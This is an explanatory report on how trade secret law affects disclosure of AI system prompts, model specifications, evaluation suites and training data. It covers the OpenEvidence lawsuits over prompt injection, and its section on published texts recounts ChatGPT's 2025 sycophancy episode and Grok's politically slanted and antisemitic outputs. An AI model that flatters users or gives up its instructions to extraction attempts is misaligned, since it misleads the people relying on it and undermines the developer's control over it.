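# Trade secret protection and outside scrutiny of AI model specifications and evaluations

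## What is a trade secret, and which parts of an AI system can be one?

A trade secret is information that gives a business an economic advantage because others lack it, and that the business takes reasonable care to keep secret. A formula, a manufacturing process or a customer list can be one. The owner does not have to register it, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Stealing the information, or passing it on in breach of a duty of confidence, is called misappropriation, and the owner can sue for it.

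AI developers hold a great deal of such information, and outsiders want to see some of it. A developer usually gives its model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally does not see. It may also write a model specification, which states how it intends the model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are published examples. Developers measure a model's abilities and safety with evaluation suites, which are sets of test tasks with their answers or scoring rules. Researchers and regulators need this kind of material to check a developer's claims about its model. Trade secret law gives the developer a reason to withhold it, because the law protects it only while it stays secret. Developers also have other reasons, including contracts, security, reputation and fear of lawsuits,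 and separating these from the effect of trade secret law requires knowing what that law covers.

### Secrecy, value and reasonable measures

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. State law largely follows a model statute, the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1985), which forty states have adopted as amended in 1985. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) requires member states to give trade secret holders a civil remedy. The directive sets a minimum level of protection, and Dubey (2026) argues that differences in national procedure still leave companies operating across borders with significant legal uncertainty.

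The federal definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers practically any business, scientific or technical information in any form, so subject matter seldom decides a case. The outcome depends on three conditions, which the American and European legal texts share in substance. The information must be secret, it must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

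Information stops being a trade secret once the people who could profit from it know it, or could readily find it out by proper means, even if the general public has never heard of it. The official comments on the Uniform Act, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, give the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to outsiders but known to foundries, so no foundry can claim it as a trade secret. The directive adds that a particular combination of components can be secret even if the components are not, which matters for anything a company assembles from public material.

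Under the American wording, the information must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it. A fact that would only embarrass a company, and that no competitor could use, fits this wording poorly. Under the directive's looser recitals, information is commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete.

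According to the Uniform Act's commentary, the reasonable measures that courts have accepted include telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling entry to a plant. Courts do not require extreme or unduly expensive precautions. An owner can lose protection by revealing the secret through carelessness, advertising or an article in a trade journal.

### Misappropriation and what stays lawful

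A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it through improper means, or by disclosing or using it without consent in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone else to break a confidence. Later recipients can also be liable. For example, a company that takes a secret from an employee who is breaching a duty of confidentiality has misappropriated it if the company knew, or had reason to know, of that duty.

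Competitors are free to discover the same information independently. They may also reverse engineer a product they acquired honestly, working back from the product to how it was made. According to the American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in a handbook for practitioners, every state's trade secret law permits this. If the work is long and expensive, whoever does it can hold a trade secret in the result, so several firms may own the same secret.

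The remedies for misappropriation are heavy. Under the United States Code's *Civil proceedings*, a federal court can forbid actual or threatened misappropriation. It can award the owner's losses plus any gain to the wrongdoer that those losses do not already reflect, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add as much as twice that amount, so a $10 million loss can lead to a $30 million judgment. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may order property seized before hearing the other side. European courts can issue injunctions, order the destruction of documents and award damages, though the directive does not require member states to provide for punitive damages.

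Injunctions generally last only as long as the wrongdoer's unfair head start. The Uniform Act's drafters give the example of an industry with three firms, in which A owns a valuable secret, B misappropriates it, and a court forbids B to use it. C then lawfully works out the secret from A's product. All three firms now know the secret, so it is no longer a trade secret, and B can have the injunction lifted once its head start is gone.

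### Where contract differs

Much of what people call trade secret protection comes from contracts. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing whatever information the parties specify, even information that would fail every test above, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Trade secret law covers less information, but it also makes people who never signed anything liable, such as a burglar. The Uniform Act leaves contractual remedies alone, and its drafters explain that it concerns duties imposed by law rather than duties people take on voluntarily. Contracts and trade secret law often work together, since a signed NDA is good evidence of reasonable measures and creates a duty of confidence that can support a misappropriation claim.

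A contract can also restrict conduct that trade secret law allows. According to a summary by RIIPL, an institute at Rutgers University, research by the law professor Camilla Hrdy shows that companies like OpenAI make users accept terms that limit reverse engineering of their models. As written, the federal statute never treats reverse engineering as an improper means, so a user who breaks such a term faces a greater risk from a contract claim than from a trade secret claim. Users have less protection in Europe, where the directive guarantees the freedom to study and test a product they lawfully possess only if they have no valid legal duty to refrain. Under its recitals, a contract can create such a duty.

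### Why the law favours silence, and the case for it

A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to describe the invention publicly, in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. In return, the inventor can exclude everyone else, including independent inventors, for twenty years, according to *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. A trade secret can outlast any patent, but publication ends its protection. A US appeals court held in 1985 that this is true "even if inadvertent or accidental", as quoted in Mondaq's *ChatGPT Business Use May Cause Loss of Trade Secret Protections*.

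Publishing is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. Trade secret law offers nothing in exchange for publication, so waiting is the safe course as far as that law is concerned.

Hrdy thinks the usual considerations favour secrecy over patents for at least some parts of AI technology. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), she names algorithms, code, training data, system prompts and model weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training). These are easy to keep secret. Applying for a patent may mean disclosure in as little as 18 months, the patent office may reject the claim as an abstract idea, and a company that wins a patent will struggle to detect whether a rival is infringing it.

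The classic defence of trade secrecy comes from Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion for the US Supreme Court in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), also in WIPO's collection. Harshaw, a chemical manufacturer, began research on crystals for detecting radiation in 1949, spent more than $1 million, and by 1966 could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. Former employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which had a 17-inch crystal about eight months after its founding. Burger reasoned that firms would do less research if the law let former employees take trade secrets to competitors.

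He also argued that trade secret law helps knowledge circulate. Without it, firms would share what they knew with only a few trusted and expensive insiders, spend more on physical security and refuse to license their methods. Small companies would suffer most. He did not think that abolishing the law would lead firms to publish more of what cannot be patented, because they would have no reason to apply for patents either way. The same reasoning applies to much of what outsiders want from AI developers. A company that could not sue over a leaked list of test results could still keep the list private, and might guard it more closely.

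Burger based his argument on incentives and had little data. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the outcome, had "no doubt" that trade secrecy sometimes keeps inventors from seeking patents and so deprives the public of their disclosures. The sharing that Burger praised is also among people who have promised secrecy, and legal protection does not always lead to even this limited sharing. CMS's *European Commission publishes report on the legal protection of trade secrets* summarises a Commission study that found many firms willing to share data but hesitant, partly because they feared losing control of it.

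Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, argues that trade secret protection for AI has gone too far. She objects that companies can claim proprietary protection for source code, algorithms, datasets and training materials, and she wants explicit public-interest exceptions. Kilic also notes that American law treats trade secrets as intellectual property, and that the U.S. Supreme Court treated them as property under the Constitution in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), whereas the European directive creates no exclusive right.

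### Applying the test to an AI system

Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, writes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that an AI company's trade secrets could include model architecture, training data, system prompts, research ideas and even the fact that it is pursuing a certain capability. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh adds that specific "nuts and bolts" information usually qualifies more easily than general description, because it gives a rival more to copy.

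A training dataset fits that standard well. Many of its documents may be public web pages, but the developer's selection, its filtering and the proportions in which it mixes sources are not public, and they cost money to work out. A broad statement that the developer filters its data reveals almost none of this.

Knowledge of what failed can also be a trade secret. The Uniform Act's drafters included it because lengthy and expensive research proving that a process will not work could be of great value to a competitor. If a laboratory spends six months on a safety technique and finds it useless, its rivals would save six months by learning of the result. That potential saving makes the finding protectable, and it is also why other safety researchers would like to read it.

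An unpublished evaluation suite usually qualifies as a trade secret too. Good test tasks are costly to write, and a competitor who obtained them could avoid that expense or train a model to do well on them. Hattingh imagines a novel and efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise, so even a short description might reveal the secret.

Test results are a harder case. Anyone with access to a released model can run comparable tests, so a score may be readily ascertainable. Results for an unreleased model are a stronger candidate because rivals could learn from them what is coming. A poor safety score for a product already on the market is perhaps the weakest candidate, at least in the United States. The statute requires information to derive value from being unknown to those who could profit from it. The developer may badly want to hide a poor score,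 but the harm from disclosure would come mainly from customers and critics.

A system prompt can meet the value condition if the developer has spent months refining it. The company OpenEvidence calls its prompt a "crown jewel". Secrecy is harder to show, because a user can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions just by asking. Hrdy considers it quite arguable that information is not subject to reasonable precautions if simple prompting can extract it without much time, cost or effort. She also notes that courts give great weight to technical barriers such as passwords, and to terms of use that restrict what users may do. A long prompt behind working safeguards is therefore a plausible trade secret, but a three-line instruction to be polite is not.

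Model specifications fit the definition of a trade secret least well. A published specification is not secret. An unpublished one could qualify in principle, but much of it would be general statements about conduct that users can observe, and a rival would gain little from reading that a model should be honest. The developer's methods for training a model to follow the specification are a far better candidate, and publishing the specification need not reveal them.

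Facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but only if they meet the ordinary definition, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States. The European recitals exclude from the definition the experience and skills that people gain in the normal course of their work.

All these judgments are provisional, because no office examines a trade secret before its owner asserts it. Whether precautions were "reasonable under the circumstances", or whether experts in the field could readily have found something out, depends on evidence that usually comes out only in a lawsuit. Hattingh observes that until then firms have an incentive to treat anything that might qualify as a trade secret as though it did. A court may protect fewer secrets than a company claims. In *Kewanee*, Harshaw claimed forty, and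 the trial court granted an injunction on twenty. A federal court can make a company that sues in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees, but a company that stamps a document "trade secret" and never sues over it doesn't run that risk.

### One test suite, three routes out of the company

Suppose a developer spends $2 million writing 2,000 tasks that test whether a model will help a user sabotage a power grid. It stores the tasks and answer key on a restricted server, which forty employees can access, all under confidentiality agreements. No other company has anything similar. The test suite is very probably a trade secret.

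If the developer posts the tasks and the answer key on its website, they immediately lose trade secret protection against everyone, and the developer cannot restore it by changing its mind the next day. Rivals may study the suite and train on it without misappropriating anything, because published literature is a proper source of knowledge, although copyright may still limit copying of the text. If the developer posts only 200 sample tasks and keeps the rest on the server, the rest can stay secret.

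If the developer instead shows the whole suite under an NDA to an outside evaluator, an independent body that checks its safety claims, that disclosure does not by itself destroy the trade secret. Under the rule Burger stated in *Kewanee*, an owner can confide a secret without losing it if the recipient has a duty, even an implied one, not to use or disclose it. The Uniform Act's drafters likewise regard controlled disclosure as consistent with secrecy. A developer therefore cannot refuse all outside testing on the ground that any disclosure would forfeit its rights.

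Whether shared information remains a trade secret depends on whether the recipient promised to keep it confidential. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes a plaintiff who used ChatGPT to create frameworks she said were proprietary, then sued OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The court dismissed her trade secret claims because she had voluntarily disclosed the material to OpenAI. Hrdy points out that ChatGPT's ordinary terms don't promise users confidentiality, while OpenAI's terms for business customers do.

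An evaluator who posted the tasks online would be liable for both breach of contract and misappropriation. If the evaluator published only the finding that the model gave dangerous help in 30 per cent of the tasks, the trade secret claim would depend on whether that figure meets the definition of a trade secret, which is doubtful if the model is on sale. The contract claim would depend on the wording of the NDA, and a broadly drafted NDA could forbid publishing even that finding.

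If one of the forty employees leaks the suite, that employee has broken a duty of confidence and is liable for misappropriation and breach of contract. The employee could also be prosecuted. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* gives a maximum of ten years in prison for theft of trade secrets for financial gain, and fifteen where the theft benefits a foreign entity. An employee who sold the suite would fit the description of theft for financial gain far better than one who gave it away out of conscience.

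Whether the suite remains a secret depends on how widely it spreads. If it goes to a single rival that knows where it came from, the rival is liable too, and a court can still order it to stop using the tasks and return them. If the suite spreads across the internet until everyone in the field has it, it is no longer a secret, even though the developer did nothing wrong. The employee still owes damages, but few employees could pay $2 million. Under the directive, a court may keep an injunction in force against the person responsible for the leak, but must lift one against a defendant who did not help make the information public.

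Some leaks carry no trade secret liability. The directive requires courts to dismiss a claim if the defendant revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The United States Code grants a narrower immunity for certain confidential reports of suspected violations of law.

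## Does trade secret law stop developers from publishing system prompts and model specifications?

In 2025 OpenEvidence, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought three lawsuits that raised the question of whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from medical research. In February it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. In June it sued Doximity, which runs a professional network for American doctors, and another competitor, Veracity Health. In each suit it accused a rival of improperly accessing its product to find out how it worked. All three suits ended without a judgment on the trade secret question, but the arguments show how much a developer would give up by publishing its prompt.

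### What OpenEvidence alleged

A chatbot normally combines the user's message with a hidden system prompt and sends both to the model as a single command. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed against Pathway, gives the example of an order-tracking service, where the customer types an order number and the software inserts it into a hidden instruction to look up that order. Because the model has to respond to whatever people type, a user can write a message that leads it to disclose the hidden prompt, a technique known as prompt injection.

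OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used the technique dozens of times. The full version of OpenEvidence's product was free, but only licensed medical professionals could use it. Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, lived in Montreal, but according to OpenEvidence he registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Pensacola, Florida, to get access. Some of his messages asked openly for the system prompt, and others hid the request in a question about a drug. After OpenEvidence demanded that Pathway stop, Pathway allegedly returned while engineers were still installing barriers to keep it out.

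OpenEvidence did not know what, if anything, Pathway had obtained. It argued that the prompt was worth stealing because a company writes one after studying the market, its users and the gaps its competitors have left. It said the text therefore contains much of the company's competitive advantage. The prompt also sets the model's role, area of expertise and rules for answering.

OpenEvidence did not object to competitors testing each other's products, which is common. It compared such testing to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's drink, but said extracting the system prompt was more like sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe. The second comparison fits the use of false credentials well, but it fits the messages less well, because Mullie typed them into the same box as every other user.

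### Pathway's answer

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (June 2025) describes the dozens of alleged attacks as one 15-minute chat in November 2024. Pathway said the chatbot had replied each time, in varying words, that the question was outside its scope. It also said Mullie had used his real name and email address and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number to enter. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering had opened a Pathway account while posing as a credentialed physician. The two accounts of Mullie's registration can both be partly true, since a person can give his own name with somebody else's number.

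Pathway's first legal argument was that OpenEvidence had never said what its secret was. A plaintiff must describe a trade secret clearly enough for a court to separate what the law protects from what it does not. OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel", but it had not shown the text to the court, even under seal. A sealed filing would have kept the prompt confidential while letting the judge see whether it reflected months of refinement or was a page of ordinary instructions to be accurate and polite.

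Pathway pointed out that some leading AI companies, such as Anthropic, publish their system prompts, and that OpenEvidence had not explained why its own deserved more protection. Anthropic's publication proves that system prompts are not inherently secret, but it does not reveal what OpenEvidence wrote, so OpenEvidence's prompt could still be a valuable secret. Published prompts do make it harder for a company to claim that its own is special, because a court can compare the two and ask what a rival would gain from the difference.

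Pathway's second argument was that it had taken nothing, and that the federal statute does not cover a failed attempt to acquire a secret. This looks strong against a claim for damages, since a company that has kept its secret has lost little. It is weaker against an injunction, because federal courts can also forbid threatened misappropriation, and OpenEvidence had alleged both actual and threatened acquisition.

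Pathway also challenged the claims that did not depend on secrecy. It argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers, does not apply to a website that anyone can use in limited form without logging in. It also argued that the terms of use could not bind it, because the site did not make unregistered visitors click to accept them and Massachusetts courts do not enforce terms of that kind. This second argument was weaker for Mullie, because he had registered an account.

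Another claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing digital locks on copyrighted works. Pathway cited a 2024 recommendation by the head of the US Copyright Office. Pathway read it to mean that adversarial prompts are not circumvention, because no technological feature distinguishes them from ordinary prompts. The Office had been considering research on AI systems, so its view matters as much to independent researchers, who use the same techniques and worry about the same laws, as to commercial rivals.

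### Improper means or reverse engineering?

Lawyers and academics who followed the Pathway case mostly doubted the trade secret claim. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, described getting models to reveal their prompts as a competitive sport and a widely practised form of reverse engineering, which trade secret law allows. That allowance would not cover the use of stolen credentials, if OpenEvidence could prove it, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

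The hard case is a user with a legitimate account who simply asks the model for its system prompt. Fabio Marino, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that such a user could argue there was no misappropriation. Another lawyer, Agatha Liu, thought that hacking an AI product to reveal its prompts was "not a good thing, but it's not terribly illegal". Terms of service that prohibit extraction might help show that a user's methods were improper, but they are weaker evidence that a secret existed. Hrdy said that if a company bans reverse engineering and then releases its AI to the public, the information is still easy to ascertain and "shouldn't really be a trade secret".

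An older case, *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), points the other way. A federal appeals court found that hiring someone to photograph a construction site's layout from a plane might be an improper means, even though the site was visible from the air. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, noted in the same Bloomberg Law article that aerial photography was expensive in 1970, but anybody can now look at satellite pictures. What counts as improper, or as readily ascertainable, changes with the tools people have. Goldman expected a court to decide eventually that a developer had done enough to protect its model, even if a clever user could still get round the defences.

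In *Will AI Upend IP?*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) compare system prompts with source code, the human-readable text of a computer program. A software company can sell a program to millions of people and keep its source code as a trade secret, partly because it is difficult to reconstruct the source code from the version that machines run. Like source code, a system prompt determines how the product behaves and is hidden from the user. But a system prompt is easier to recover, because developers build language models to give complete and helpful answers, and those answers may include the prompt.

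The two lawyers, from the firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, think courts may still find prompt injection improper, especially where it violates the platform's terms of use. In that case the prompt could remain a trade secret even though it is easy to extract. Writing about the Doximity suit, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details that a model gives out freely can still qualify as a trade secret.

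Whether an extracted prompt counts as a trade secret should depend on whether an honest user could easily have obtained it. Suppose a rival uses false credentials to log in to a service for licensed doctors and obtains the prompt with one simple question. If any licensed doctor could have obtained the same text with the same question, it was readily ascertainable by proper means and so was not a secret, even though the rival's access was improper. If the prompt came out only after weeks of elaborate attempts against working safeguards, that favours the developer both on whether the text was readily ascertainable and on whether the rival used improper means.

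Gershenson and Pope observe that stronger defences make a prompt harder to extract and more likely to merit legal protection. A company that hopes to sue over its prompt one day therefore needs guardrails and restrictive terms now, and it cannot publish the text. Grimmelmann doubted that the guardrails would hold, because training a model to enforce them has proved extremely hard.

### How the three lawsuits ended

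Doximity announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. That October, OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway without prejudice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). This meant it could bring the claims again, and it planned to pursue its allegations in the Doximity case. A week later, it told a California court that it had settled with Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). OpenEvidence had accused Veracity of violating the terms of service to access the product and obtain information from it.

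Only the Doximity case remained, and it had begun as a trade secrets case like the others. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets*, OpenEvidence claimed that Doximity had used stolen data to develop its own AI products faster. Doximity replied that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", as quoted in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025), and brought counterclaims for false advertising and defamation.

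On 29 October 2025 OpenEvidence amended its complaint, and the new version no longer included a trade secret claim. Doximity's quarterly report for the period ending June 2026 lists the claims in the amended complaint as computer fraud, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interference with movable property, in this case computers). In January 2026 the court dismissed the trespass claim and let the other three proceed. At that stage a court decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would be enough in law, so it had not found that Doximity did anything wrong.

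OpenEvidence and Doximity obtained a pause in their case for mediation in June 2026 and had settled by 20 October (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). No judge had by then ruled on whether OpenEvidence's prompt was a trade secret, or on whether prompt injection is an improper means of acquiring one.

OpenEvidence may have dropped the trade secret claim for tactical reasons. To keep it, the company would have had to describe the prompt precisely and prove that somebody had acquired it, and Pathway had challenged the claim on both points. The contract and computer fraud claims did not require a precise description of the prompt, since a user can break a website's terms whether or not anything behind it is secret. Those claims were more usable for a company in OpenEvidence's position, and neither requires a company to hide its prompt. A developer could publish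 its system prompt and still sue a rival who used false credentials to enter a restricted service.

### What developers publish anyway

Several of the companies with the most valuable models have published a great deal about how those models are meant to behave. If trade secret law were a strong deterrent, these companies should be the least willing to do so.

OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, explaining that people should be able to understand and discuss the choices involved in shaping a model's behaviour. Among other things, the document sets out whose instructions take priority when the developer, a business customer and a user want different things, and it works through examples of good and bad answers. In February 2025 OpenAI put a longer version into the public domain under the Creative Commons CC0 dedication, so anyone, including competitors, may copy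 and adapt it. OpenAI could have published the text and kept the copyright, as a company that feared imitation would have done.

OpenAI has not routinely published ChatGPT's system prompts, and its Model Spec does not include the data or scoring methods OpenAI uses to train models to follow it.

Anthropic publishes both kinds of document. Since August 2024 it has posted the system prompts for its Claude apps, with the date of each change. The constitution it published in January 2026, also under CC0, explains the values and priorities it wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training. Anthropic says it publishes the constitution so that readers can tell Claude's intended behaviours from unintended ones and give useful feedback. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Anthropic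 also gives Claude more specific guidelines that are not part of the constitution. In 2025 the published system prompts left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which users extracted and posted themselves.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing after an embarrassment. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok started to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change, and said that it hoped to strengthen trust in Grok. If the prompts had been valuable secrets, their value did not stop xAI from giving them up within days of a scandal.

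By the end of 2025, Google had published policy guidelines for its Gemini app, but not the app's system prompt or a behavioural specification on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. OpenAI published a specification but not its prompts, xAI did roughly the reverse, and Anthropic published both. All four companies were subject to the same trade secret law, so the law cannot by itself explain why they made different choices.

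### What developers withhold more often

These documents are a small part of what outsiders would like to know. The broadest measure of how much companies disclose about the rest is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. The 2025 edition, published that December by Wan and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each item it disclosed adequately. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, the model's properties, and its distribution and use after release.

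The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, partly because the researchers revised the indicators, which made the test harder, and added companies that earlier editions had not covered. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM works under the same trade secret law as its American competitors, which is further evidence that the law leaves companies considerable freedom to disclose. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose lawyers want to know where a model's data came from, and it has less to lose from disclosure than a company whose main asset is its newest model.

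xAI's score is instructive for another reason. The company had been publishing Grok's system prompts for months when the index appeared, and it still came joint last. Releasing a prompt costs little and reveals little about how a company built its model.

According to Wan and colleagues, companies were most opaque about training data, training compute (the amount of computation used to build the model), and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Trade secrecy is a plausible reason for withholding the first two, but copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to disclose data, which governments have had to contend with when requiring training data summaries. Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for withholding information about a model's effects on its users. Usage figures have some commercial value, but many companies may simply not have measured the effects,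 or may not want to report them. The index records what companies disclose, so it doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

Companies have become more secretive about research findings, as they have about training methods. In its complaint against Pathway, OpenEvidence quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2024 that major technology companies were publishing fewer papers than is typical in science because they had come to regard their results as trade secrets. According to the report, some researchers would not work on planes or in coffee shops for fear that somebody might read their screens. OpenEvidence had an obvious interest in portraying secrecy as normal, but people do not usually accept such inconvenience to protect information they consider worthless.

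### Why a specification is easier to give away

The simplest explanation for the difference is that a rival gains little from reading a specification, which also makes it a poor trade secret. A specification like OpenAI's describes goals that most developers share, and the expensive knowledge is how to achieve them.

System prompts vary more. Grimmelmann described OpenEvidence's prompt to Bloomberg Law as "a really thin layer of instructions" that customised an existing model, and he thought the company had exaggerated the harm. If he was right about how the product worked, that may explain why OpenEvidence fought so hard over the prompt. A business that builds on somebody else's model has fewer secrets of its own, and its prompt may be one of the main things that distinguish it from competitors using the same model. Anthropic and xAI train their own models, so a rival that copied their prompts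 would still lack the models. This may be why large laboratories have published prompts while a smaller company went to court over one.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Users have extracted the prompts of most popular chatbots and posted them online, often within days of release. A developer that publishes first gives up a secret it would probably have lost anyway, and can provide the accurate text and explain it. Anthropic published its constitution after a leak of this kind. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of a document about its character and values. Amanda Askell, who led the work at Anthropic, confirmed that the passages came from a real document used in training and said the company intended to release the full version. That plan seems to have predated the leak, so the leak may have affected only the timing.

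Publishing the rules can also build trust. Doctors, businesses and governments may prefer a model whose rules they can read, and a developer can point to those rules when critics accuse it of building in a political bias. xAI's decision suggests that this benefit is greatest after a scandal. But a published specification also gives users a standard to cite in complaints, which can be a reason not to publish one. A company that promises in writing that its model will not flatter people makes it easier to show that the model does, and a regulator or a plaintiff may cite the promise against the company.

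Security is a more defensible reason than trade secrecy for withholding parts of a prompt. Publishing instructions for recognising requests for help with a weapon could help someone word a request to avoid detection. This concern doesn't depend on trade secret law, and it justifies withholding a few passages better than withholding a whole prompt, so a developer concerned only with security could publish the rest.

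The evidence suggests that trade secret law only weakly deters developers from publishing a general specification. It is probably a stronger deterrent to publishing system prompts for companies like OpenEvidence, whose products depend on them, and is likely to be the strongest deterrent to disclosing the training methods that turn a specification into behaviour. However, the evidence covers few developers, and companies that decide against publishing seldom say why.

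### Is the published text the one in use?

Publishing a document does not show that a company uses it. When OpenAI released the first Model Spec, it said that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from guidelines it had used in training. In later versions, OpenAI warns that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to praise almost anything they wrote, including plainly bad ideas. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The model could depart from the specification without anyone having lied, because the unpublished training process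 rewarded something other than the specification's stated aim. Because the specification was public, critics could say with confidence that the flattery was a failure by OpenAI's own standard.

A system prompt is an exact string of text that the model receives, so a published copy either matches it or does not. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, journalists found a recently added instruction in the public repository not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI then removed it. Publication had let outsiders identify a possible cause, but xAI's apology attributed the failure to an update in code upstream of the bot, which had brought old instructions back into use. Anyone who had read only the published prompt would have missed those instructions.

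The same limit applies to any developer that publishes only part of what its model receives. Before the user types anything, software can add the date, the user's location, stored memories, descriptions of tools and special rules for certain customers. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own apps, not to products that other companies build on Claude through its programming interface. Those companies write their own instructions. A patient using a hospital's chatbot can read the model's constitution without learning what instructions the hospital gave it.

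Outsiders have two main ways to check. They can test whether a model behaves as its specification requires. This reveals large departures but cannot show that the developer trained the model on that document, since a different one might produce similar behaviour. They can also extract the text and compare it with the published version. Extraction is imperfect because a model may make up plausible instructions when asked for its real ones. The text is unlikely to be made up if the same long passages recur word for word across many attempts, and Weiss relied on this kind of repetition to reconstruct the Claude document. Askell said that such extractions are not always completely accurate, but that most were fairly faithful.

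OpenEvidence has also sued its rivals over prompt extraction. Someone who extracts a prompt that the developer has already published in full takes no secret. If the extraction reveals an unpublished passage, the developer could argue that the passage was still a trade secret. The developer's terms of use may also prohibit attempts at extraction, regardless of the result. A researcher checking whether a company's disclosure is complete therefore runs the greatest legal risk when the disclosure is incomplete.

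An outside evaluator with confidential access could check this more reliably. The developer would show the evaluator the full text its servers send to the model and a log of changes, and the evaluator would state publicly whether the published version matched. Trade secret law would not prevent this, since the evaluator would owe a duty of confidence, but the developer would have to agree to the inspection and let the evaluator announce a mismatch.

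## Can a government make a developer disclose what its training data contains?

A government can require developers to disclose information about their training data, one of the subjects on which they disclose least. California did this in September 2024 with Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). xAI sued in federal court to block enforcement, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without payment, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow. xAI has so far failed to get the law suspended, but no court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

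### What AB 2013 requires

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers that offer a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, which Judge Jesus Bernal listed in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data in them, the number of data points, and how the data serve the system's purpose. It must state whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent. It must also describe any cleaning or processing, give the dates when it collected and first used the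 data, and disclose any use of synthetic (computer-generated) data.

The law requires developers to disclose much less than the data themselves, and it lets them give dataset sizes in general ranges. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her which sources to check and when the company collected from them, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

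The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security, flying aircraft or national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets, as Hattingh notes. Other AI transparency laws let developers leave trade secrets out of what they publish.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. AB 2013 also does not define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and much of the litigation concerns that omission.

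### What xAI says it would lose

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that California might still find this summary inadequate and demand more.

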